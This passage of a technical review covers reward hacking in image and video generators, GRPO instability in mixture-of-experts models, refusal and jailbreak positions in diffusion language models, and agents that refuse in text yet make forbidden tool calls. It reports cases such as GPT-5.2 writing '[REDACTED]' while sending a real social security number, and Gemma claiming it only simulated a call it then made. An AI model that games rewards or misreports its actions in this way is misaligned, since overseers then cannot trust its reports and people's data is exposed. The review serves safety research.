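| HPS (human preference) | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ORM (match to prompt) | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| GDino (object detection) | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| UnifiedReward (quality and match) | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ImageReward (human preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 |
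| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

If a tie counts as half, the eight existing reward models scored the undistorted image higher in 39% to 68% of pairs. GDino and ORM usually gave both images the same score, which provides no training signal against distortions. When their scores differed, the undistorted image scored higher about three quarters of the time. MANIQA and Aesthetic Score gave the distorted image the higher score in about 60% of pairs, so training on either could encourage distortions.

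ArtifactReward, the paper's own addition, was right 80% of the time. It asks an existing vision-language model, with no further training, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and uses the probability of "no" as the score. An automatic search found the wording of the question that worked best on about 200 labeled images. The 80% could be too high if any of those images also appear in the 202 pairs.

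They then repeated the training with ArtifactReward added to each reward. GPT-4o rated the realism of the resulting images on the WISE benchmark from 0 to 1.

| Training reward | 1B model | 1B, ArtifactReward added | 7B model | 7B, ArtifactReward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| GDino | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
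| HPS and GDino | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Adding ArtifactReward improved realism in every case, although aesthetic ratings often fell, partly because the colors became less exaggerated. The original rewards all raised the smaller model's realism, so they did it less harm than the distorted pictures suggest. In the larger model, HPS and GDino lowered realism, perhaps because its realism was higher to begin with. ArtifactReward still got 39 of the 202 pairs wrong, so a model trained for longer might learn to exploit it too.

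This failure comes from the limits of what the reward models can detect. Diffusion doesn't cause it, since Janus-Pro has exact probabilities for its tokens, so the repairs to step rewards and clipping wouldn't fix it. A reward model for image questions has the same problem when it scores answers by their wording alone.

### Small differences in score

GRPO can also magnify a reward model's errors, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rewards of 0.701, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.701 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, even if the difference of 0.001 is only noise or a slight bias toward bright colors.

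Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pref-GRPO* that this causes much of the reward hacking in image generators, because reward models often give very similar scores to images generated from the same prompt. When they trained FLUX.1-dev with UnifiedReward as the reward model, the score kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark.

Their repair uses a model that compares two images at a time. The reward for image $i$ in a group of $G$ is its win rate, the share of the other images that it beats:

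$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}(y_i \succ y_j)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the judge prefers image $i$ to image $j$, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then computes advantages from the win rates as usual.

Using win rates as rewards doesn't stop GRPO from magnifying small differences. If the judge ranks eight images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, however similar the images are, so the best one always gets an advantage of about 1.5. The method therefore helps only if the judge can order similar images more reliably than separate scores can. Wang and colleagues argue that it can, because choosing the better of two similar images is easier than giving each an accurate score.

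On UniGenBench, the paper's test of how well images follow detailed prompts, the original FLUX.1-dev scored 61.3. Training with the scoring model HPSv2 lowered this to 58.8, training with UnifiedReward raised it to 63.6, and Pref-GRPO raised it to 69.5. Pref-GRPO also did best on three image-quality scores that none of the training runs had used. Some of the gain may come from a better reward model, because Pref-GRPO used UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons before it chooses, while the other runs used simpler scoring models.

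### Videos that stop moving

Video generators can raise their reward by reducing motion, since a still scene is less likely to flicker or distort. Choi and colleagues trained Wan2.1, a video model with 1.3 billion parameters, on different combinations of rewards. They measured motion with VBench's Dynamic Degree, the share of videos with substantial movement.

| Training reward | Dynamic Degree | VBench overall |
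|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2% | 76.0 |
| VideoAlign: text match, motion quality and visual quality | 2.8% | 71.0 |
| VideoAlign with HPSv3 in place of visual quality | 5.6% | 80.4 |
| The same, plus a reward for movement | 75.0% | 84.1 |

The third row is the most worrying because movement almost disappeared while the overall score rose by more than four points, so a developer who checked only the overall score would have missed the problem. VideoAlign (also known as VideoReward) includes a motion-quality score, but that score seems to reflect how clean the motion looks more than how much there is. *GraftOOD* (2026) reports a run in which the motion-quality reward rose while Dynamic Degree fell.

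Choi and colleagues used their own training method, but GRPO can also reduce movement. In *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026), GRPO with two existing reward models reduced movement in a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1. With the paper's own reward model, which adapts its criteria to the prompt, Dynamic Degree, a measure of movement, rose from 58.6 to 70.8. *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) found that training on HPSv3 alone made videos more static, and that adding a motion reward counteracted this.

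Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether reward models favor stillness in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*. They made three altered versions of each edited video, two with repeated frames and one completely frozen. A random scorer would give an altered version the top score 75% of the time, because three of the four versions were altered. A reward that combined appearance with consistency between frames did so in 97% of cases, and VideoReward's motion-quality score did so in 98%. VideoReward's overall score did so in 76%, which suggests that it is barely sensitive to lost motion rather than biased toward stillness.

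People, by contrast, preferred the original video to a version with repeated frames in 96% to 98% of votes. Human labels may still be one source of the bias, since *DenseDPO* reports that labelers tend to prefer clean slow-motion clips to lively clips with artifacts. The two findings are compatible because repeated frames make a video stutter, while slow motion can look smooth.

A reward model's bias doesn't always carry over to the generator it is used to train. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned two video editors with the combined reward, motion fell by 61% in the first and rose by 19% in the second. They then built a reward model that receives the differences between frames as an extra input. They trained it to reject both stilled videos and videos with artificial shaking, so that it wouldn't simply reward movement. With this model, motion rose by 1% in the first editor and 9% in the second.

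Choi and colleagues' simpler reward for movement uses optical flow, which tracks how far things move between frames. VBench also measures movement with optical flow, so the rise to 75% partly reflects training on a measure close to the one used in the test. The gain in overall quality is also smaller than it looks, because the original model scored 83.1 with the guidance developers normally use to make videos follow their prompts, one point below the trained model. The training method also matters. On SkyReels, which animates still images, two other methods using the same mixture of rewards reduced Dynamic Degree from 64.6% to 47.6% and 51.2%, while Choi and colleagues' method raised it to 72.4%.

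When training puts too much emphasis on movement, a model can raise its motion score by making the picture flicker or the camera shake, as Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*. They also found that scores within a group grew closer together during training, so GRPO magnifies smaller and smaller differences. Their method, TaRoS, gives less weight to rewards that no longer separate the videos. On Wan2.1, the total VBench score was 79.6 before training, 79.5 after standard GRPO with VideoAlign and 79.8 with TaRoS. With a larger vision-language model as the judge, standard GRPO reached 79.7 and TaRoS 80.6.

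Stopping training early can limit the damage from a poor reward. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) reports that a video model trained on VideoAlign improved at first and then declined, while one trained on PickScore soon fell far below the original. A KL penalty can also help. In *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026), adding one usually made the videos look better but lowered their reward scores, as one would expect if part of the reward came from exploiting the reward model.

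### Speech and music

Flow models also generate and clean up sound, and the same conversion works for them. *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026) applies it to a model that removes noise from speech. To save computation, the method adds randomness only in a window of early steps and trains only on those steps. Liu and colleagues describe another approach, used in the text-to-speech system F5R-TTS. The system's model predicts both the average velocity and its variance, which makes each step random without changing the sampler, but developers have to retrain the pretrained model first.

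Audio generators could fail in similar ways to image and video generators. If a speech model is rewarded for how accurately software can transcribe its output, a flat, slow reading may score at least as well as a natural one. A music model could produce the same arrangement for every prompt, just as the image model trained on PickScore ended up with a single style. Developers can check for both problems by generating several clips per prompt, measuring how much pitch, timing and instrumentation vary, and asking listeners to compare the clips with the original model's.

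## Text models with a different architecture

Changing how a text model is built can break an alignment method even when the prompts, replies and judges stay the same. Reinforcement learning can fail in mixture-of-experts models because the sub-networks that compute a token's probability can change from one update to the next. In diffusion language models, refusals can fail because the model may not write the start of its reply first.

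### Routing changes in mixture-of-experts models

GRPO divides each token's new probability by its old one and treats the ratio as a measure of how far training has moved the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small change in the weights can also make the router choose different experts. The token's probability then comes from different sub-networks and can change sharply for reasons unrelated to the reward. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10% of the experts used for the same reply changed after each update.

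Suppose a routing change lowers the probability of one token in a 100-token reply from 0.5 to 0.05 and leaves the other tokens' probabilities unchanged. That token's ratio is 0.1, so in a high-scoring reply it gets a tenth of its usual weight. A rise from 0.05 to 0.5 does more damage. The ratio is then 10, so in a low-scoring reply GRPO pushes the token's probability down with ten times the usual weight. Clipping doesn't prevent this because it limits high ratios only in high-scoring replies.

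Zheng and colleagues' method, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), uses one ratio for the whole reply:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i|x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log\rho_{i,t}\Big)$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. In the example it is $0.1^{1/100}\approx 0.98$ for the fall and $10^{1/100}\approx 1.02$ for the rise. GSPO clips this ratio instead of the token ratios, and gives every token in the reply the same weight:

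$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_i\hat{A}_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(s_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)\right]$$

In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, GRPO converged properly only with Routing Replay, a technique that makes the new model use the old model's experts when computing the ratios. Routing Replay uses extra memory and communication between processors, and it may limit what the model can learn. GSPO trained stably without it and did better than GRPO on mathematics and programming with the same amount of computation.

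### Why GSPO helps

GSPO's tighter limits are also part of the explanation. Zheng and colleagues let its ratio fall 0.0003 below 1 or rise 0.0004 above it, whereas their limits for GRPO were 0.2 and 0.27. The example reply's ratio of 0.98 is far outside GSPO's range, so if the reply had scored badly, GSPO would have dropped all 100 tokens from the update because of one. A tenfold fall in one token's probability stays within the lower limit only if the reply is longer than about 7,700 tokens.

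*Rethinking GSPO* (2025) argues that the ratio stays stable even if 10% of tokens switch experts. That holds only if the increases and decreases in those tokens' probabilities roughly cancel. If those tokens all became ten times less likely, the ratio would be 0.79.

GSPO discards a lot of data, clipping a share of tokens about 100 times as large as GRPO's. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested whether this clipping accounts for the benefit by training Qwen3-30B-A3B with GSPO's clipping, both with and without weighting each reply by $s_i$. The learning curves mostly overlapped. This preliminary result suggests that GSPO works mainly by leaving out replies whose probability has shifted too far, whatever caused the shift.

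A developer who switches from GRPO to GSPO therefore also has to change the clipping limits. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns that GSPO's ratio would almost never reach a limit of 0.2, which would leave updates unrestrained. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) points out that GSPO's single ratio hides which tokens deserve credit, and that tight limits can slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) tries to recover some of that detail by working with segments of a reply.

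### Repairs that take routing into account

GSPO makes training less sensitive to routing changes but doesn't measure them. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, first tried freezing the router, which kept the model from adapting, and replaying old routes, which restricted exploration and hurt performance. Their own method, RSPO, lets the router change but gives less weight to tokens whose routing has shifted. The weight for token $t$ of reply $i$ is

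$$\gamma_{i,t} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\log r^{(\ell,k)}_{\text{new}} - \log r^{(\ell,k)}_{\text{old}}\big|\Big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $K$ is the number of experts the old model used in each layer, and $r^{(\ell,k)}$ is the router's score for one of those experts. If the scores typically double or halve, the weight is 0.5. RSPO also sets a minimum weight, because training suffered when tokens with large shifts counted for almost nothing.

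Peng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *PADD*, later compared the same methods on two models. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen3-30B-A3B (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (Peng and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V2-Lite (Peng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 72.9 | 37.2 |
| GRPO | 71.5 | 71.4 | 46.8 |
| GSPO | 76.4 | 76.3 | 53.2 |
| RSPO | 77.1 | 77.2 | 54.3 |

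GRPO made the Qwen model slightly worse than no training at all, but it raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's score by almost 10 points. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had much more room to improve, so its gains from training may have outweighed the damage from unstable routing. GSPO beat GRPO by about 5 to 6 points in each column, and RSPO added only about one more. Peng and colleagues' method scored higher on both models, but it also learns from a teacher model, so it's unclear how much of its lead comes from its penalty on routing changes.

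These tests are all in mathematics, and the rewards come mainly from checking the answer. Routing changes would disturb GRPO's ratios in the same way if a model were rewarded for refusing harmful requests, but the results don't show how much worse it would become at refusing them.

### A collapsed run and a healthy one

Verma's book includes two plain GRPO runs on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The first failed at step 10 with its reward stuck near −0.95. The later, shorter run finished without failing. Verma concludes that the failure depends on the training recipe, the reward and the length of the run.

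The first run, which used GRPO, seems never to have improved much, so "collapse" may be the wrong word for it. Its best reward was −0.951, and a GSPO run on the same model started at −0.96. The GSPO run's reward rose to −0.25 by step 20, and its accuracy on held-out problems rose from about 1% to 30%.

The two runs show that GRPO doesn't always fail on a mixture-of-experts model. They don't establish what made the difference, because there was only one run of each kind and more than one thing may have changed between them. A short healthy run also doesn't show that a longer one would stay healthy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GRPO's validation score fell sharply between roughly steps 200 and 500 and only partly recovered later.

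Preventing a collapse also doesn't guarantee a good model. Verma stabilized the router in two other ways, but accuracy was 55.5% with a frozen router and 65.0% with noise added to the router's inputs. The lower accuracy with a frozen router agrees with Zhang and colleagues' poor results from freezing.

### Different experts in generation and training

Even before an update, the router can pick different experts in training than it did when generating the same reply, because developers usually use separate programs for the two steps, with tiny rounding differences between them. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced Rollout Routing Replay (R3), which records the experts chosen during generation and reuses them in training.

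R3's benefit seems to depend on the setup. *Relax* (2026) found that R3 reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the reward followed the same path with and without it. Training was stable even without R3, so the comparison couldn't show whether R3 prevents collapses. R3 made each training step 32% slower in an existing training system but only 1.9% slower in Relax's own. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes another training system, uses R3 in several of its recipes for mixture-of-experts models but not in its reference run for GLM-5.2. Measuring the mismatch first is an easy way to decide whether R3 is worth trying.

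### Why refusal training acts on the first tokens

Diffusion language models raise a different problem, which starts from a known weakness of ordinary chat models: refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of the reply. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain this weakness by how much each token contributes to learning. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of $p$, supervised training raises that token's score in proportion to $1-p$.

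Suppose a model without refusal training gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.02 as the first word of its reply to a harmful question. The push toward that word in training is one minus its probability, or 0.98. Once the reply reads "Sorry, I can't help with", the model might give the next word a probability of 0.9, so the push is only 0.1. Training therefore mostly teaches the model to begin a refusal, which it then completes because it already tends to continue a reply the way it started. The same tendency makes a harmful reply likely to continue once it has begun.

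Lyu and colleagues checked this with Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful reply. The probability of the next token rose steeply after the first few positions and then leveled off at around 0.5. Their proof assumes probabilities close to 1, but at 0.5 the push is still half its maximum. The proof therefore explains why early tokens get more of the training, but probably not why later ones would get almost none.

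An autoregressive model writes its reply from the first token to the last, while a diffusion language model can fill in tokens in a different order. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the masked tokens, keeps some of its predictions, usually the most confident, and masks the rest again. Each prediction can draw on tokens later in the reply, so a phrase in the middle can influence the opening.

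Training is also different. It hides tokens at random, so the model often has to predict the end of a refusal with little of the beginning visible. The later tokens are then no longer easy to predict, so Lyu and colleagues' explanation doesn't carry over directly. But if the training examples contain only complete refusals, the model isn't trained to refuse when part of a harmful answer is already in place.

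### Which tokens decide whether a reply is safe

Two studies reached opposite conclusions about which part of a reply matters most for safety. *Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) tested LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, on 100 harmful questions, fixing a short phrase in each reply before the model answered. Harmful answers became more common as the phrase was moved from the start of the reply toward the middle. The paper concluded that the middle tokens matter most for safety.

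In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that the start of a reply has the most influence on whether the reply is safe. They fixed a complying phrase in the replies of models with safety training, and a refusing phrase in the replies of base models, which have no safety training. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe reply, by the phrase's position in the reply.

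| Model and fixed phrase | No phrase | At the start | A quarter in | Three quarters in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Instruct, complying | 1.3% | 93.9% | 51.1% | 29.7% |
| Dream-Instruct, complying | 1.9% | 74.1% | 20.5% | 5.1% |
| LLaDA-Base, refusing | 86.3% | 7.7% | 35.1% | 41.9% |
| Dream-Base, refusing | 66.5% | 10.9% | 35.8% | 60.4% |

The most likely reason the two studies disagree is their wording. Xie and colleagues used a general agreement to help at the start and a phrase from the middle of a set of instructions further in, so they changed both the phrase and its position. Wang and colleagues kept the phrase the same, so their study is the better test of position. The two studies also used different questions, reply lengths and judges.

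Both studies show that a phrase can affect safety without being at the start. Wang and colleagues also say that early choices matter regardless of position. The results for LLaDA fit that claim, but in Dream a phrase placed three quarters of the way through had little effect.

The step at which a word is set also matters, separately from its position. In *DIFFUGUARD*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) set the first word of LLaDA's reply to "Sorry" at different points in a 64-step process. The earlier they did this, the fewer harmful replies the model gave. An early change reduced the rate of harmful replies by about 23 percentage points more than one made midway.

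With ordinary prompts, diffusion language models usually write the earlier parts of a reply first. Xie and colleagues found that LLaDA filled in its replies roughly from left to right, for both harmless and harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues found that the words "sorry" and "can't" usually appeared within the first 8% of steps and the first 8% of positions. A diffusion language model can therefore perform much like an autoregressive one on a standard refusal test and still be vulnerable to attacks that interfere with the order of writing. Developers need to test for such attacks separately.

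### Refusals that appear and then disappear

Diffusion language models often come close to refusing before they give an unsafe answer. Wang and colleagues checked whether the model's best guess at any of the first 16 positions was ever a word associated with refusal. It was in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies, but the model kept such a word in only 4% of them. These guesses lasted about 21 steps on average in safe replies, compared with 7 in unsafe ones.

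The 98% may be too high. The researchers built their list of refusal words by removing words that were also common in replies to harmless prompts, but those prompts were all programming tasks. Dream's list still contains "really" and "information", which can easily appear in a helpful answer. The difference in how long the signal lasts is better evidence, since the same kind of list applies to safe and unsafe replies.

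Li and colleagues found that, on jailbreak prompts, LLaDA gave high probabilities to refusing words at some positions and complying words at others in the same step. They suggest that keeping the most confident predictions can then discard the refusal. When they instead chose at random which predictions to keep, the rate of harmful replies fell by about 10 percentage points, but the text got worse.

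### Defenses for diffusion language models

Two of the proposed defenses change only how the model generates text. One of them, Wang and colleagues' RAEC, looks for refusal words in the early steps and positions. If these words stay likely for three steps in a row and clearly outweigh complying words, RAEC fixes the most likely one in place.

The gains are modest for LLaDA and larger for Dream. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, unsafe replies fell from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream. Under an attack designed for diffusion language models, they fell from 40.5% to 34.0% for LLaDA and from 26.5% to 12.8% for Dream. On another set, StrongREJECT, LLaDA's rate rose from 1.3% to 1.6%, a difference of probably one reply. Scores on school mathematics and news classification barely changed, but neither test measures over-refusal.

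Li and colleagues' DiffuGuard adds randomness to the choice of which predictions to keep, mostly in the early steps. At step $n$ of $N$, it ranks the prediction at position $i$ by

$$(1-\alpha_n)\,c_i + \alpha_n R_i, \qquad \alpha_n = \alpha_0\Big(1-\frac{n-1}{N-1}\Big)$$

where $c_i$ is the model's confidence, $R_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\alpha_0$ sets the initial amount of randomness. By the last step the choice depends on confidence alone, which protects the quality of the text. DiffuGuard also compares the model's internal state on the full prompt with its state on the underlying request. If they differ too much, it masks suspicious parts of the reply again and has the model rewrite them.

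DiffuGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 47.9% to 14.7% across four models and six kinds of attack. The drop is much larger than RAEC's, but the two studies used different attacks and judges, so the figures don't show which method is better. DiffuGuard's check depends on separating the underlying request from the text an attacker added, which could be difficult with an unfamiliar attack.

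Xie and colleagues' MOSA trains the model with reinforcement learning so that a refusal becomes more likely, and a harmful continuation less likely, between the 20th and 60th tokens of the reply. The refusal includes an end-of-text token, so the reply should stop early even if an attacker controls its opening, though it may still contain a few dozen harmful tokens.

Xie and colleagues report that models trained with MOSA resisted eight attack methods better than models given the same training aimed at the opening tokens. This supports training beyond the opening, even if the middle isn't the most important part of the reply. But the training used 3,000 harmful questions and no harmless ones, so the model could learn to insert refusals too readily. Training data for the ELBO-based version of DPO could include harmless questions with helpful answers as the preferred outputs, though it would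 also need examples that start from a partly harmful reply.

### Models with a fixed-size memory

State-space models and models with linear attention also change the architecture, but they still write one token at a time. An ordinary attention layer stores information about every earlier token. These models instead keep a summary of fixed size and update it as they read. Hybrids combine the two, as Verma describes for Qwen3.5, where three quarters of the layers use a form of linear attention called Gated DeltaNet and the rest use ordinary attention. Leaving out its mechanism for forgetting, the update is

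$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,k_t\big(v_t - S_{t-1}^{\top}k_t\big)^{\top}$$

Here $S_t$ is the summary after token $t$, $k_t$ is the key under which the layer stores the new information $v_t$, and $\beta_t$ sets the size of the update. The term in parentheses is the difference between $v_t$ and what the summary already holds under $k_t$, so the layer writes only that difference.

These models give exact token probabilities, so DPO and GRPO need no new formulas, but the software can still fail. Verma's training run for a hybrid model crashed because the system lacked the specialized code for the linear layers and used a faulty substitute. Large Qwen3.5 models are also mixture-of-experts models, so they have the routing problem too.

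Verma's experiments with these models concern training and speed, not refusals. The fixed-size summary can't keep every detail of a long text, so a safety instruction at the start of a conversation might lose its influence as the conversation grows, unless the ordinary attention layers preserve it. A developer could test this by putting the same safety instruction at the start of short and long harmless conversations and the same harmful request at the end, then comparing the drop in refusals with that of a conventional model. Repeating the test with harmless requests would show whether the model had lost the instruction or had only become less ready to refuse.

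## Carrying refusals from chat over to tool calls

A model running as an agent often carries out requests that it refuses in chat, even when no retraining could have damaged its refusals.

*SAFEARENA* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025), an early test of web agents, gave five models from 2024 250 harmful tasks on four mock websites, such as posting abuse on a forum. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 64% of the tasks, GPT-4o 31% and Qwen2-VL-72B less than 1%. Even Claude usually started on a task before refusing it. GPT-4o completed 23% or 35% of the tasks, apparently depending on whether an automatic check of the website or a language model scored the runs. Tur and colleagues concluded that safety training transfers poorly to web tasks, but they didn't pose the same tasks in chat, so the results don't show how many refusals were lost in the move from chat.

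### Refusing in words while making the call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira tested six leading models of early 2026 in 17,420 runs, of which 13,533 contained a harmful request. The models had mock tools holding planted personal data in six fields, including finance and school administration. Each request ran under three system prompts: a neutral one, one that told the model to check that a call was authorized before making it, and one that encouraged it to call tools proactively. The table shows the share of harmful requests that led to no forbidden call. The last two columns count only runs in which the model called at least one tool.

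| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt | Neutral, tool used | Safety, tool used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 24% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 11% | 15% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 15% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 14% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 14% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 11% | 15% |

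Changing the system prompt moved the rate by 21 percentage points for Claude and 57 for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek unexpectedly called fewer tools under the prompt that encouraged tool use, and so made fewer forbidden calls. The reason is unknown.

Claude's lead comes mostly from using tools less often. It made no tool call in 74% of runs under the neutral prompt, and when it did call a tool, it was not much safer than the other models. The safety prompt also worked mainly by preventing calls. Making no call is usually the right response to a harmful request, since in most of the six fields any call to a tool holding personal data counted as forbidden.

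Even under the safety prompt, models refused in words but also made a forbidden call in 219 runs. These were about 5% of the runs with that prompt, and about one in seven of those with a forbidden call. In the other runs with a forbidden call, the final reply either contained no refusal that the scoring software recognized or revealed some of the planted data.

Some of the 219 cases may be less contradictory than they look. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final reply, so a model could have looked up the data, seen that it was private and then declined to share it. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) ruled out that explanation in a different test. It examined the text that seven open models wrote in the same turn as a call, before the tool had returned anything, and found a refusal alongside 33.6% of the harmful calls.

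The transcripts in *Mind the GAP* give some idea of how this happens. In its reasoning during one run, Claude identified the request as a jailbreak and resolved not to help bypass security. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would determine whether the user had permission. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply while putting the real social security number in the tool call.

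### Requests that models refuse in chat

Every run in *Mind the GAP* had tools available, so it can't show what the models would have done in chat. Gupta and colleagues compared chat with tool use in five open models, using 2,304 prompts. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call when it had tools. The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, gives the corresponding percentage for requests the model did not refuse in chat.

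| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Refusal rates in chat poorly predict how models compare once they have tools. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen made unsafe calls on more than twice as many of the requests it had refused as Llama did. Still, each model was less likely to make unsafe calls on requests it had refused in chat than on those it hadn't. The difference was largest for Llama, so some of its chat refusals seem to carry over.

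Even without jailbreak-style pressure, models sometimes refused a request in text but still made the unsafe tool call. Adding pressure raised the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls by 14 percentage points for Qwen and 6 for Mistral, but didn't raise it for the other three models. In one run with pressure, Gemma wrote that it had only simulated a search of privileged legal files and would not execute it, but it made the call anyway.

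### Separating the tools from the wording

Gupta and colleagues' chat and tool prompts also differed in wording, so the tools may not explain the whole gap. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) uses identical prompts and reports that violations rose from 0% without tools to as much as 85% with them. But a model without tools can't make a forbidden call, so the 0% was guaranteed. More usefully, the paper also reports that the same prompts led to refusals in text.

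In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public benchmark for agents. They kept each request the same and changed the instructions and tools around it in separate steps. The table shows refusal rates for four of the models.

| Model | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in text | Told to make the call |
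|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |

Describing the model as an agent in the system prompt had little effect on refusals without tools. Showing the models the tools lowered refusals in all eight, even with instructions to reply in text. This step accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop, and the instruction to make the tool call accounted for most of the rest.

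The sizes of these drops are less certain than their direction. Rodríguez and colleagues used a language model to judge replies in the runs without tools, but scored the runs with tools by whether the tested model called one of the functions the task required. Part of the drop could come from this difference in scoring.

### The refusal signal before a tool call

In each of their five models, Gupta and colleagues also computed a refusal direction from chat prompts and measured how strongly the model's internal state pointed along it just before the output began. This signal was weaker with tools in four of the models and about the same in Llama. It also predicted unsafe calls in all five. In random pairs of one run with an unsafe call and one without, the signal was weaker in the unsafe run 76% to 86% of the time.

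To test whether the weaker signal causes unsafe calls, they restored it to its level in chat:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_{\text{tool}} + \big(\hat{\mathbf{d}}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_{\text{chat}} - \hat{\mathbf{d}}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_{\text{tool}}\big)\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\text{tool}}$ and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{chat}}$ are the internal states for the two versions of a request, and $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one. The intervention prevented 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13% to 34% of the other models'. In most of these cases the model made no call, and only 3% to 9% of unsafe calls became safe ones. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to influence whether a model acts, but to have little effect on how safely it acts.

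The experiment may understate the role of refusal, because the refusal directions it used were imperfect. Removing a true refusal direction should make a model refuse less in chat. Removing Qwen's direction instead raised refusals of harmful chat requests from 78% to 94%, and removing a corrected version of Gemma's raised them from 66% to 100%. Llama's results are also hard to compare with the main test, because it made unsafe calls on 29% of harmful requests there but on 45% to 61% in the experiments on its internal state, before any intervention.

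Rodríguez and colleagues found that models still represent harmfulness when they have tools. A direction computed from chat separated harmful tool requests from harmless ones fairly well in all eight models. But at the same level of represented harmfulness, the models were less likely to refuse with tools than in chat. The gap in refusal rates was largest, at 43 to 98 percentage points, for the requests represented as least harmful. Tools thus seem to raise the threshold for refusing, as a blank image does in some vision-language models. Automatically generated attack text also broke refusals more easily when the models had tools.

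A higher threshold would explain why models refuse flagrant requests with or without tools but let milder ones through. It also suggests that any fix that only lowers the threshold will make a model refuse more harmless requests.

### Safety prompts and steering

The easiest remedy is a system prompt, but its effect depends on the model. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, a safety prompt reduced the share of requests refused in chat that still led to unsafe tool calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma, from 63% to 39% for Qwen, and only from 25% to 23% for Mistral. When Nawal and colleagues combined a safety warning with a tool description that discouraged unsafe use, average tool use on harmful requests across six models fell from 57% to 43%, though it rose slightly for Qwen2.5-7B.

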